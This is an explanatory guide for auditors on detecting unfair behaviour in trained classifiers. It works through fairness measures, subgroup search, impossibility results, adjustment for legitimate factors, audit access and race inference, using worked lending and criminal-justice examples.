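# Finding and Explaining Unfair Behaviour in Trained Classifiers: Methods for Auditors

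## What an auditor measures, and why checking one attribute at a time is not enough

A trained classifier is a computer model, fitted to past examples, that assigns each new case to a class, such as "approve" or "reject", or "high risk" or "low risk". Banks use classifiers in lending, courts use them to help with bail decisions, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and employers to screen applications. A fairness audit examines how such a model treats different groups of people. The auditor may work for the organisation that owns the model or be an outsider, such as a regulator, researcher or journalist.

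Most audits compare men with women, or one racial group with another. These comparisons can show no difference even when the model treats a narrower group, such as younger women, much worse than everyone else. Finding such a group is a different task from comparing two groups chosen in advance.

### Scores, thresholds and the auditor's table

Most classifiers work in two stages. The model first turns the recorded features of a case (income, debts, payment history) into a score, often an estimated probability of some outcome. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, such as approving a loan for everyone who scores above it and rejecting the rest. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, explain that the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a bad loan costs the lender as much as a lost customer, the best rule is the most accurate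 one, which approves anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds one half. If a bad loan costs far more, the threshold should be higher.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, with 620 as a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. In their data, people with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of falling at least 90 days behind on some account within about two years. Under that cutoff, an applicant at 621 qualifies for the prime rate and one at 619 does not, although their risk is almost the same.

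The auditor usually has a table with one row per case, showing the person's protected attributes (sex, age, race and so on) and the model's decision. It may also include the model's score, the label (the recorded outcome, such as whether the person repaid), or both. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) assume an auditor who sees protected attributes, labels and decisions, but may not know what other features the model uses. For instance, a credit scoring company might use purchased consumer data that it never disclosed. The auditor can measure approval rates without labels or scores, but error rates require labels, and calibration requires both.

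### Measures for groups

In the formulas below, Ŷ is the decision, Y the label, R the score and A the group. The vertical bar means "among". For lending, Ŷ = 1 means approval and Y = 1 means the person repays.

The simplest measure is the gap in favourable rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The demographic parity gap is the share of group a that the model approves minus the share of group b that it approves. Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero for every pair of groups. Some papers, including *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), compare a subgroup with everyone outside it, and others use a ratio instead of a difference. The measure needs no labels, which makes it easy to compute, but it also can't detect whether the approved people are qualified. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could pass by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people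 in another, in equal proportions. They also object that a perfect predictor would fail when groups repay at different rates.

Error rates answer both objections by comparing only people with the same outcome:

False positive rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

False negative rate: P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

In lending, a false negative is a person who would have repaid but whom the model turned away. Equalised odds, the standard that Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in every group. Their weaker standard, equal opportunity, requires this only of the false negative rate, so it can miss the error that matters. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a model that picks employees to dismiss, where a false positive means a good worker loses their job. An auditor therefore has to write down at the start which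 outcome counts as "positive". In criminal justice it is usually rearrest, so the harmful error is the false positive rather than the false negative, as it is in lending.

Critics also object to equal error rates. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, and equalizing them makes its predictions worse for somebody. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates show whom the model's mistakes harm, and that publishing them gives the owner a reason to collect better data. This is a good reply, but it assumes the label is accurate. If the label reflects past injustice, equal error rates measured against it are little evidence that the model is fair.

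Calibration within groups concerns the score before any threshold:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

To check calibration, the auditor takes, say, all the women with scores near 30% and counts how many had the outcome. About 30% of them should have, and the same should hold for men. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain why this matters in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 30% means something different for men and women, whoever uses the score has an incentive to treat them differently. They also proved that calibration and balanced errors can hold together only in special cases, so an auditor usually cannot demand both. Calibration is a fairly weak safeguard by itself, because ordinary training tends to produce it, at least roughly, for any group that the model can detect from the features.

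### Individual fairness

All of these measures are averages over groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the individual instead: people who are similar for the purpose at hand should get similar treatment. Their condition is

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are wholly different. Mx is the set of probabilities the model assigns to each possible decision for person x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If two applicants are at a distance of 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. The condition is strict. A hard cutoff that gives the applicant at 621 a chance of one and the applicant at 619 a chance of zero meets it only if those two people are treated as wholly different, with a distance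 of 1.

To define d, somebody has to decide how similar two borrowers are. Dwork and colleagues themselves call the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply one. Few auditors have one, so most audits compare groups instead, and the auditor has to choose which groups to compare.

### A loan example

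Later sections return to the following invented case. A bank's classifier has decided 2,000 loan applications, 500 from each combination of two sexes and two age bands.

| Approved | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Women | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Both sexes | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

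An auditor can find no gap between men and women, or between younger and older applicants, even when younger women and older men get loans 40% of the time and younger men and older women get them 60% of the time.

Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party, and they note that it can happen by design or by accident. In their own, more extreme example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women, and so accepts exactly half of each race and half of each sex. Dwork and colleagues had described the danger earlier and called it "subset targeting". In their example, an advertiser shows a product to equal shares of two groups but, in one group, picks the people least likely to want it.

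The rate for men is the average of two cells, one ten points above 50% and the other ten points below, so the deviations cancel. With four equal cells, fixing the rates for men, women, younger and older people at 50% still leaves one number free to vary. The cell rates can be 60% and 40%, 51% and 49%, or 100% and 0%, and every single-attribute check will give the same result. Ten two-valued attributes make 1,024 cells, but the overall rate and the ten single-attribute comparisons fix only 11 numbers, leaving 1,013 free to vary.

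Switching to another measure does not help. Suppose that half the people in every cell would repay, and that approval is unrelated to repayment within each cell. The false negative rate is then 50% for both men and women, but 40% for younger men and 60% for younger women. Calibration can fail in the same way. If repayment rates followed the 60 and 40 pattern and the model gave everybody a score of 50%, the score would be calibrated for each sex and each age band but miscalibrated in all four cells.

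Kearns and colleagues report that standard training methods produced similar violations on real data. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial image classifiers, where the disparities for combinations of gender and skin tone were larger than the sum of the separate disparities. They also observe that recent bias audits still mostly ignore combinations. Exact cancellation, as in the invented loan table, must be rare, but partial cancellation is enough to make a serious gap look minor.

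### How fast subgroups multiply

An auditor can also check combinations of attributes. This is easy for two attributes, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as more attributes are added.

Take subgroups that a rule can describe by joining conditions with "and", such as "women and under 30". Logicians call such a rule a conjunction. For each attribute, the rule either names one of its v values or leaves the attribute out, which makes v + 1 choices. With d attributes there are (v + 1)^d rules. One of them leaves out everything and so describes the whole population, and removing it gives

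(v + 1)^d − 1

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to two-valued attributes in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*. In the loan example, the formula gives 3² − 1 = 8 subgroups: men, women, younger people, older people and the four combinations of gender and age. Ten attributes with four values each give 5^10 − 1 = 9,765,624 subgroups, of which a single-attribute audit would cover 40.

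Realistic attributes also produce many subgroups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) considers a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. That makes 2,520 full combinations, and 4,703 subgroups if rules may leave attributes out. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.detect*, put the number of protected subgroups in US Census data at up to 5,772,124,799, far more than the US population. The count grows further if a rule may accept several values of one attribute, as in "aged 18 to 30 or over 60". *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) counts these subgroups by multiplying 2^v − 1 over all the attributes, where v is the number of values an attribute can take. Ten attributes with four values each give about 577 billion subgroups.

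Combining attributes quickly produces more subgroups than there are people to fill them. Ten attributes with four values each have 1,048,576 full combinations, so a sample of 2,000 applicants leaves at least 99.8% of them empty. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which the uncertainty about a subgroup's rate exceeds the disparity the auditor is trying to measure.

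Kearns and colleagues also note that nobody can demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong. An auditor therefore has to restrict the search to groups that a rule over protected attributes can describe. How far to subdivide those groups is harder to settle. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* treats this as partly a moral question, since stopping at single attributes needs a justification that the usual practice does not supply.

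### Checking a named group and searching for an unnamed one

Checking is easy to confuse with searching. When checking, the auditor names a group, such as women over 60, and the software computes its rates. When searching, the auditor names only the attributes and a measure, and the software looks for the group with the worst gap.

Standard fairness toolkits mostly check the groups an auditor specifies rather than search for the affected ones. Matilla and colleagues draw this useful distinction in comparing five toolkits with their own, though they had an interest in recommending theirs. Fairlearn, a widely used package, can handle combinations of attributes but does not search for the affected combination. In the loan example, an auditor who used it to calculate approval rates by sex and then by age would get 50% for both sexes and both age groups. Calculating rates by sex and age together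 would reveal the problem immediately, but the auditor would have to think of doing so. AI Fairness 360 and FairTest include some means of searching across combinations. Matilla and colleagues demonstrate their own search on invented data with three races and four age bands, in which every race and every age band has the same approval rate. Given only the names of the two attributes, the program returned the rule "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18".

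Searching many groups for the largest gap can take a great deal of computing, and Kearns and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that no fast method works on every dataset. A 20-point gap found this way is also weaker evidence than the same gap in a group the auditor named beforehand. If it is the largest of nine million comparisons, it is partly due to luck, because the search favours groups whose gaps chance has widened. A sensible auditor treats the result as a suspicion and checks that group on fresh data.

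### From disparity to unfairness

Even if the gap in the loan table is real, it is only a disparity, a measured difference in a rate. To call it unfair, the auditor needs a standard and a reason to think that nothing legitimate under that standard explains the difference. The table would look the same whether younger women in this bank's records carry more debt relative to income or the model penalises gaps in employment, which would disadvantage mothers of small children.

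More data of the same kind may not settle whether a classifier is unfair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which labels, groups and scores have the same joint statistics. In one, the score combines a relevant record, such as past driving or borrowing, with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. Most people would call that profiling. In the other, the score is a person's wealth, which governs repayment directly and differs between groups. Any test that uses only labels, groups and scores must give the same result for both situations, so it must be wrong about one of them if only one is unfair.

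Equal rates don't prove fairness either. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people hired carelessly perform worse, and their record then counts against later applicants from their group. The same textbook's chapter *Relative notions of fairness* opens with the more basic question of why differences between groups should concern anyone, and which groups should count. No formula in this section answers that question, but an auditor who uses the word "unfair" has assumed an answer, whether or not the audit explains it.

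These distinctions suggest an order of work. Before seeing any results, the auditor decides whom to compare and on which measure, because with several measures and many groups some gap will nearly always turn up. The auditor then obtains access to the model's decisions, the protected attributes and, if possible, trustworthy labels. The next step is to check single attributes and the obvious combinations, then search the remaining combinations for gaps. The auditor tests any gap for statistical significance before trying to explain it. To explain a gap, the auditor compares people who are alike except for the attribute in question, alters cases to see whether the decision changes, and traces the gap to particular features. After these steps, the auditor reports the findings to the people who can change the model.

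If they do change it, the audit starts again, because a fix can create a new gap. In the loan table, if the approval rate for older men rises from 40% to 60% and the other groups' rates stay the same, the overall rate becomes 60% for men but remains 50% for women. *CIFA* (2026), a procedure for auditing face-analysis models, makes repeating the same audit after every fix a formal step.

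## Choosing whom to compare, and on which measure

An auditor makes four choices before looking at results: which attributes may define a group, which group to compare it with, which of the model's errors matters most, and which differences between people can justify different treatment. Each choice affects the size of the reported gap.

### Groups and reference groups

Any column in the data can define a group, but most such groups are of no interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a hypothetical lender whose past data include several defaulters named Jamila, so the model learns to reject anyone with that name. On one view it discusses, this arbitrary rule is not a moral problem in itself, but becomes one if every lender trains on the same data and people named Jamila cannot borrow anywhere, or if the name stands in for race. Auditors therefore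 usually start with legally protected attributes and add others only for a stated reason.

Auditors also need a reason for their choice of reference group, because the size of the gap depends on it. In the loan example from the opening section, the bank approved 40% of younger women. That is 20 percentage points below the rate for younger men, 13 points below the rate for everyone else combined (800 of 1,500), 10 points below the overall rate, and equal to the rate for older men.

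Comparing a group with the overall rate understates the gap because the overall rate includes that group. Younger women are a quarter of the applicants, so the gap between their rate and the overall rate is only three quarters of the gap between their rate and everyone else's. Regression studies usually take the majority group as the reference, while the four-fifths rule in American hiring uses the group with the highest rate. The highest rate is a poor reference when an auditor searches thousands of subgroups, since it will often belong to a very small group whose rate is high by chance. Comparing each subgroup with everyone outside it gives a steadier reference for the search. A close counterpart, such as younger men for younger women, is more useful for explaining the gap.

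### Which error does the harm

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) describes a mother who found a live bat in her house when her daughter was a baby. The paediatrician thought it very unlikely that the child had rabies but recommended the shots anyway, because rabies is fatal without prompt treatment and missing a case would be far worse than a false alarm.

Hellman imagines a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill. In a criminal trial, she should acquit John, because a false alarm (convicting an innocent person) is much worse than freeing a guilty one. If Bill sues John for damages instead, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so she should find John liable on the same evidence.

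A formula for the best threshold gives the same verdicts. This is a simplified version of the one in Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which also counts the benefits of correct decisions:

t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The decision-maker should act when the probability of the outcome is at least the threshold t. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, t is 10/11, or about 91%, so the juror who is 75% sure of guilt should not convict. If the two errors are equally bad, t is 50%. If missing a case of rabies is 10,000 times as bad as giving unnecessary shots, t is about 0.01%.

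The auditor can choose a measure in the same way. The main rate to compare is the false negative rate for a model that screens for a dangerous disease, and the false positive rate for one that helps a court decide whom to detain.

The right measure also depends on what happens to the people the model flags. A court could use the same reoffending score to decide whom to jail or whom to offer housing and treatment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a higher false positive rate for black defendants seems unfair to them in the first case but not in the second.

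False positives and false negatives can harm different people. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a false negative in predicting reoffending costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. But a false negative mainly harms a future victim, while a false positive harms the defendant. An audit of unfairness to defendants should therefore compare false positive rates, even if the agency using the tool worries more about false negatives.

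### Why the measures conflict

When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a model usually cannot satisfy all the fairness measures an auditor might want it to.

Take a group of N people. Let p be its base rate, the share who have the outcome, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who are true positives. The group contains pN people with the outcome, and the model catches all but the false negatives:

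True positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive:

False positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives the equation that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and the false negative rate are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates have to differ as well. Here is an invented case with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups:

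| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the outcome | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups (PPV is 60%), and the model misses the same share of people who have the outcome (40%). Yet among people who do not have the outcome, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged. Lowering group A's false alarm rate to group B's 10% would create a different gap. If PPV stays at 60%, the model has to miss 85% of the people in group A who have the outcome. If it still misses only 40% of them, a flag becomes 86% reliable in group A and remains 60% reliable in group B.

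Smaller differences in base rates matter too. In the Florida data behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, Chouldechova found base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, before any threshold. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups, and that in both groups its average is x among people without the outcome and y among people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

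p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. If x is above zero, then p/(1 − p) equals x/(1 − y) in both groups, so their base rates must be the same. If x is zero, y must be 1, and the model predicts perfectly. There is no other possibility, apart from groups in which everyone or no one has the outcome. Nor does it help much to ask for approximate equality, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model close to meeting all the conditions must be close to one of these two cases.

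*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed under what conditions a calibrated score can produce decisions with equal error rates. This does not contradict Chouldechova's equation, because applying a threshold to a calibrated score can still give each group a different PPV. That difference may be acceptable if nobody relies on PPV.

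*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that, since a model will nearly always violate some fairness measure, the practical question is how large each violation is. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of measures can certify that a model is fair, because two groups can match on every measure in the list and still differ in some other way.

### The case for each standard

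Requiring equal rates of favourable decisions across groups makes most sense when the decision hands out opportunities and the labels are doubtful. Chouldechova considers this standard suitable for jobs and university places, where law or policy may call for it, but hard to justify for predicting crime. People sometimes accept equal treatment despite unequal risk. For example, airports scan everyone's bags, although some travellers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden.

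The argument for equal error rates is that people who behave in the same way should face the same chance of a mistake. Law-abiding members of one group have done nothing to deserve higher risk scores than law-abiding members of another.

Hedden (2021) compared eleven criteria in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* and concluded that calibration within groups is the only one that might be necessary for fairness. Without it, the same score is different evidence about people in different groups. Hellman (2020) had argued that equal accuracy of this kind concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about how to act.

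A bank that wants to discriminate can also do so with calibrated scores, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show. Suppose black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. The bank can score people by postcode alone and ignore their income and credit history. Its scores will be calibrated for both races, and it can use them to reject nearly every black applicant, including many who would have repaid.

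Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. Equally risky people then get the same decision, whatever their group. If each kind of error does the same harm in every case, this also gives each person the best decision the evidence allows. Accurate estimates may require the model to use protected attributes. For instance, women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk.

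### How error rates depend on the distribution of risk

In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues object to any use of error rates as a test of fairness, with diabetes screening as their example. They estimated risk for about 15,000 American adults and applied a single rule: screen anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. The rule selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, it selects 79% and 67%, a 12-point gap in false positive rates.

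To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Both groups would be worse off, because some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would miss a useful test and some white Americans at low risk would take a test that doctors would advise against.

The gap arises because more Asian Americans have risks above the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether a decision-maker applies a double standard depends on how they treat people close to the threshold (at the margin), but an error rate also includes people far from it.

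Hedden shows that this can happen even when base rates are equal. In his example, everyone carries a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and the prediction is "heads" whenever that chance is above 50%. Room A has twelve people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins. Room B has ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, each room gets ten heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The rates differ because the coins in room B are all closer to 50%, so their outcomes are harder to predict, and nobody is treated worse for being in that room.

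PPV has the same weakness. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that approves anyone at least 90% likely to repay. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants either 99% or 50%. Black borrowers will repay more often than white borrowers, so the bank seems to have held black applicants to a higher standard, although it applied the same rule to everyone.

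An error rate can improve when people's treatment gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine police arresting more black people for minor drug offences. If these people are at low risk of violence and courts release them before trial, they add to the number of correct negatives, and the false positive rate for black defendants falls. Corbett-Davies and Goel also blurred the scores that a model of violent reoffending gave black defendants. False positive rates became equal across races only when those scores were barely better than random. This is a serious problem for the argument, described in the opening section, that publishing error rates encourages owners to collect better data.

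The mathematics is right, but error rates can still be useful to an auditor. Hellman accepts that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but argues that they are a reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the model may be compounding an earlier injustice. Hedden also accepts that they can be evidence of unfairness.

A single threshold is only as fair as the score it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model trained on arrests can overstate black people's risk. The bank that scores by postcode also applies one threshold to everybody. People from disadvantaged groups may also lack the records that would show they are reliable, which the philosopher Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness" (discussed in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*).

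The argument for one threshold also assumes that an error is equally harmful whoever it affects. Bail set too high may harm a poor family more than a rich one, and Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that such differences could justify different thresholds. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most definitions of bias judge decisions by the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. He would instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the statistical properties of algorithms have much to do with what happens to people.

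An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute separately points out that each prediction in Hedden's coin example uses only the person's own coin, whereas most machine learning predicts one person's behaviour from other people's data. This weakens the example, but the diabetes figures, which come from an ordinary statistical model, support much the same point.

*Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) observes that popular toolkits still rely on error rates, so auditors will keep encountering them. It makes sense to report them with each group's base rate and score distribution. If people with equal scores get different decisions depending on their group, the auditor has found a double standard. If they get the same decisions, the gap in error rates between groups comes from the scores, and the auditor should ask whether the scores and the labels they are based on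 are reliable.

### Adjusting for legitimate factors

Groups may also differ in ways relevant to the decision. An auditor can allow for this by comparing only people who are alike on legitimate factors, but the result depends heavily on which factors the auditor chooses.

Take the younger applicants from the loan example and divide them by some factor F:

| Approved | Younger men | Younger women |
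|---|---|---|
| Without F | 280 of 400 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| With F | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| All | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Suppose first that F is heavy debt, and that people with heavy debts often fail to repay. An auditor without data on debt sees a 20-point gap and may conclude that the model penalises women. But comparing people with similar debts removes the gap. The auditor adjusted for too little, so a justified difference looked like unfairness. Statisticians call this mistake omitted-variable bias.

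Now suppose that F is a break in employment, that many of the women took one to care for small children, and that people with such breaks repay just as reliably as everyone else. The numbers are the same, and adjusting for F again reduces the gap to zero. This time the adjustment hides the problem, an error called included-variable bias, because the model rejects more women by needlessly penalising employment breaks. The auditor cannot distinguish the two situations using the approval figures alone, and has to find out whether F is relevant to repayment.

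Jung and colleagues give the example of the Duke Power Company, which in 1955 began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, excluding most of its black employees. In 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that the requirement was unlawful because it had little to do with job performance. Comparing only employees with the same education would have made the racial gap look smaller by removing the effect of the rule in dispute. The disparity would have been lawful if the company had shown that the job needed a diploma.

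Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression to deal with both mistakes. The analyst first estimates each person's risk from all the available information, including protected attributes. The analyst then compares decisions between groups among people with the same estimated risk, without adjusting for anything else. Finally, the analyst tests how strong an unrecorded factor's effect would have to be to overturn the results.

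In the loan table, this method gives the right answer in both cases. If F is heavy debt, people with and without it have different risks, so the method makes a separate comparison within each group and finds no gap. If F is an employment break and all 1,000 applicants are equally likely to repay, the method compares them together and finds the 20-point gap.

When applied to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011, the method showed that officers searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. A standard regression that adjusted for every recorded variable hid much of this disparity, producing substantially smaller estimates.

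The method needs an outcome that the auditor can trust, and it treats a factor as legitimate to the extent that it predicts that outcome. Some people would reject that assumption. If a bank turns down a black applicant because of a low income, that income may well predict repayment, but it may itself be the result of discrimination. Some philosophers go further and argue that such disadvantages are part of what race is in a society, so comparing black and white people "with the same income" misdescribes the groups. Better statistics will not resolve this disagreement, but an auditor can settle the list of factors before seeing how each one changes the gap, give a reason for each, and publish the raw gap beside the adjusted one.

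## Getting access, attributes and outcomes that can support a finding

After choosing the groups and the measure, an auditor still needs data on decisions, protected attributes and outcomes. Few auditors get good data on all three, and the gaps limit what they can conclude.

### What each kind of access allows

Some auditors have only summary statistics. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices, which count a model's correct and incorrect predictions for each group, to investigate the tax authority's model for detecting childcare allowance fraud. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the results still served in court as evidence of indirect discrimination.

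A confusion matrix gives favourable rates and error rates, but only for the groups the owner tabulated. An auditor with one matrix for men and one for women cannot detect the problem affecting younger women in the loan example. Owners can protect privacy by adding random noise to the counts (differential privacy). In simulated audits, Zaccour and colleagues found that this seldom misled the auditor unless the noise was very heavy or the sample had fewer than about 5,000 people. Small intersectional subgroups are therefore the hardest to audit from noisy counts.

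Individual records let the auditor form any group the columns allow, but poor data can hide or reverse a disparity. Zaccour and colleagues trained one model to predict reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and another to predict public health insurance coverage in New York, then degraded the audit data. When the true racial gap in the reoffending model was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the wrong direction, as did 25% of samples of 500. Leaving out an important input before querying the model made large gaps look smaller. Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) performed worst. One well-known generator, PrivBayes, produced data that showed no disparity whether the real one was small or large.

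An auditor who has records but cannot get the model's decisions can train a copy from the owner's description of the model. In the reoffending case, this approach needed about 2.6 times as many records to be similarly reliable, even though the copy used the correct model type and settings. An auditor may learn little about the original from a less faithful copy.

Black-box access avoids this problem because the auditor queries the model itself. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider it the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor cannot determine from either one how the finished model behaves. Queries also let the auditor test cases that have not yet arisen, even before deployment. But queries do not show who applies, and a gap among invented applicants may be larger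 or smaller than the gap among the bank's real ones, so the auditor also needs realistic records.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model and see its outputs. They distinguish this from grey-box access (some internal information, such as probabilities), white-box access (everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access (training data, code, documents and the owner's own tests). Their main objection to black-box audits is that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they can find failures but can't rule them out. A model can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. When queries do reveal a problem, they give little indication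 of its cause.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (November 2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained neural networks to audit them by estimating the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest auditing networks. Giving the networks access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This is unsurprising, since the gap is the difference between two averages of a classifier's outputs.

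The two papers are compatible because Casper and colleagues focus mostly on rare failures and their causes, often in large language models, while Goyal and colleagues measured a simple gap in classifiers with five inputs. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank approves fewer younger women should ask for more records before asking for the model's internals. Internals may matter sooner with language models. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) found signs of dependence on protected attributes that their black-box tests had missed.

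Training data and documents are most useful for explaining a gap. If the bank's past records contain very few younger women, the model may predict their repayment badly. That is a reason to measure the model's error rates for younger women, but it doesn't prove that those rates are higher.

### When protected attributes are missing

Many classifier owners don't know their customers' race. American rules require lenders to collect it for mortgages but generally bar them from collecting it for other credit.

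Where the law allows it, the best solution is to ask people for the attribute and keep their answers from whoever makes the decisions. Those who answer may differ from those who decline, so the auditor should compare the model's decisions for the two groups. The auditor can also link the records to a file that contains the attribute. Some American states record race in their voter files, and *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) uses these files to improve a method of inferring race. Linking to voter files gives the auditor people's own answers, but only for registered voters, and some matches will be wrong.

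The method that Greengard and Gelman improved is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which infers race from a person's surname and address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s the surname and g the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in that area. The sum runs over all groups r′, so the probabilities add up to one.

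Suppose that 60% of people with some surname are white and 40% are black, and that an area contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 6 in 10,000 of its black people. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for black, so someone with that surname in that area has a 2.4 / (0.6 + 2.4) = 80% probability of being black. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a person named Diaz in the postal area 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic.

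The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption fails when relatives settle near each other. The formula also relies on census tables, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their less common names.

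Even accurate probabilities of race can give the wrong gap in approval rates. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people of race A and 30 of race B, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of race A and 30% of race B, a 40-point gap. If the auditor assigns everyone the most common race in their neighbourhood, the estimated gap is 100 points.

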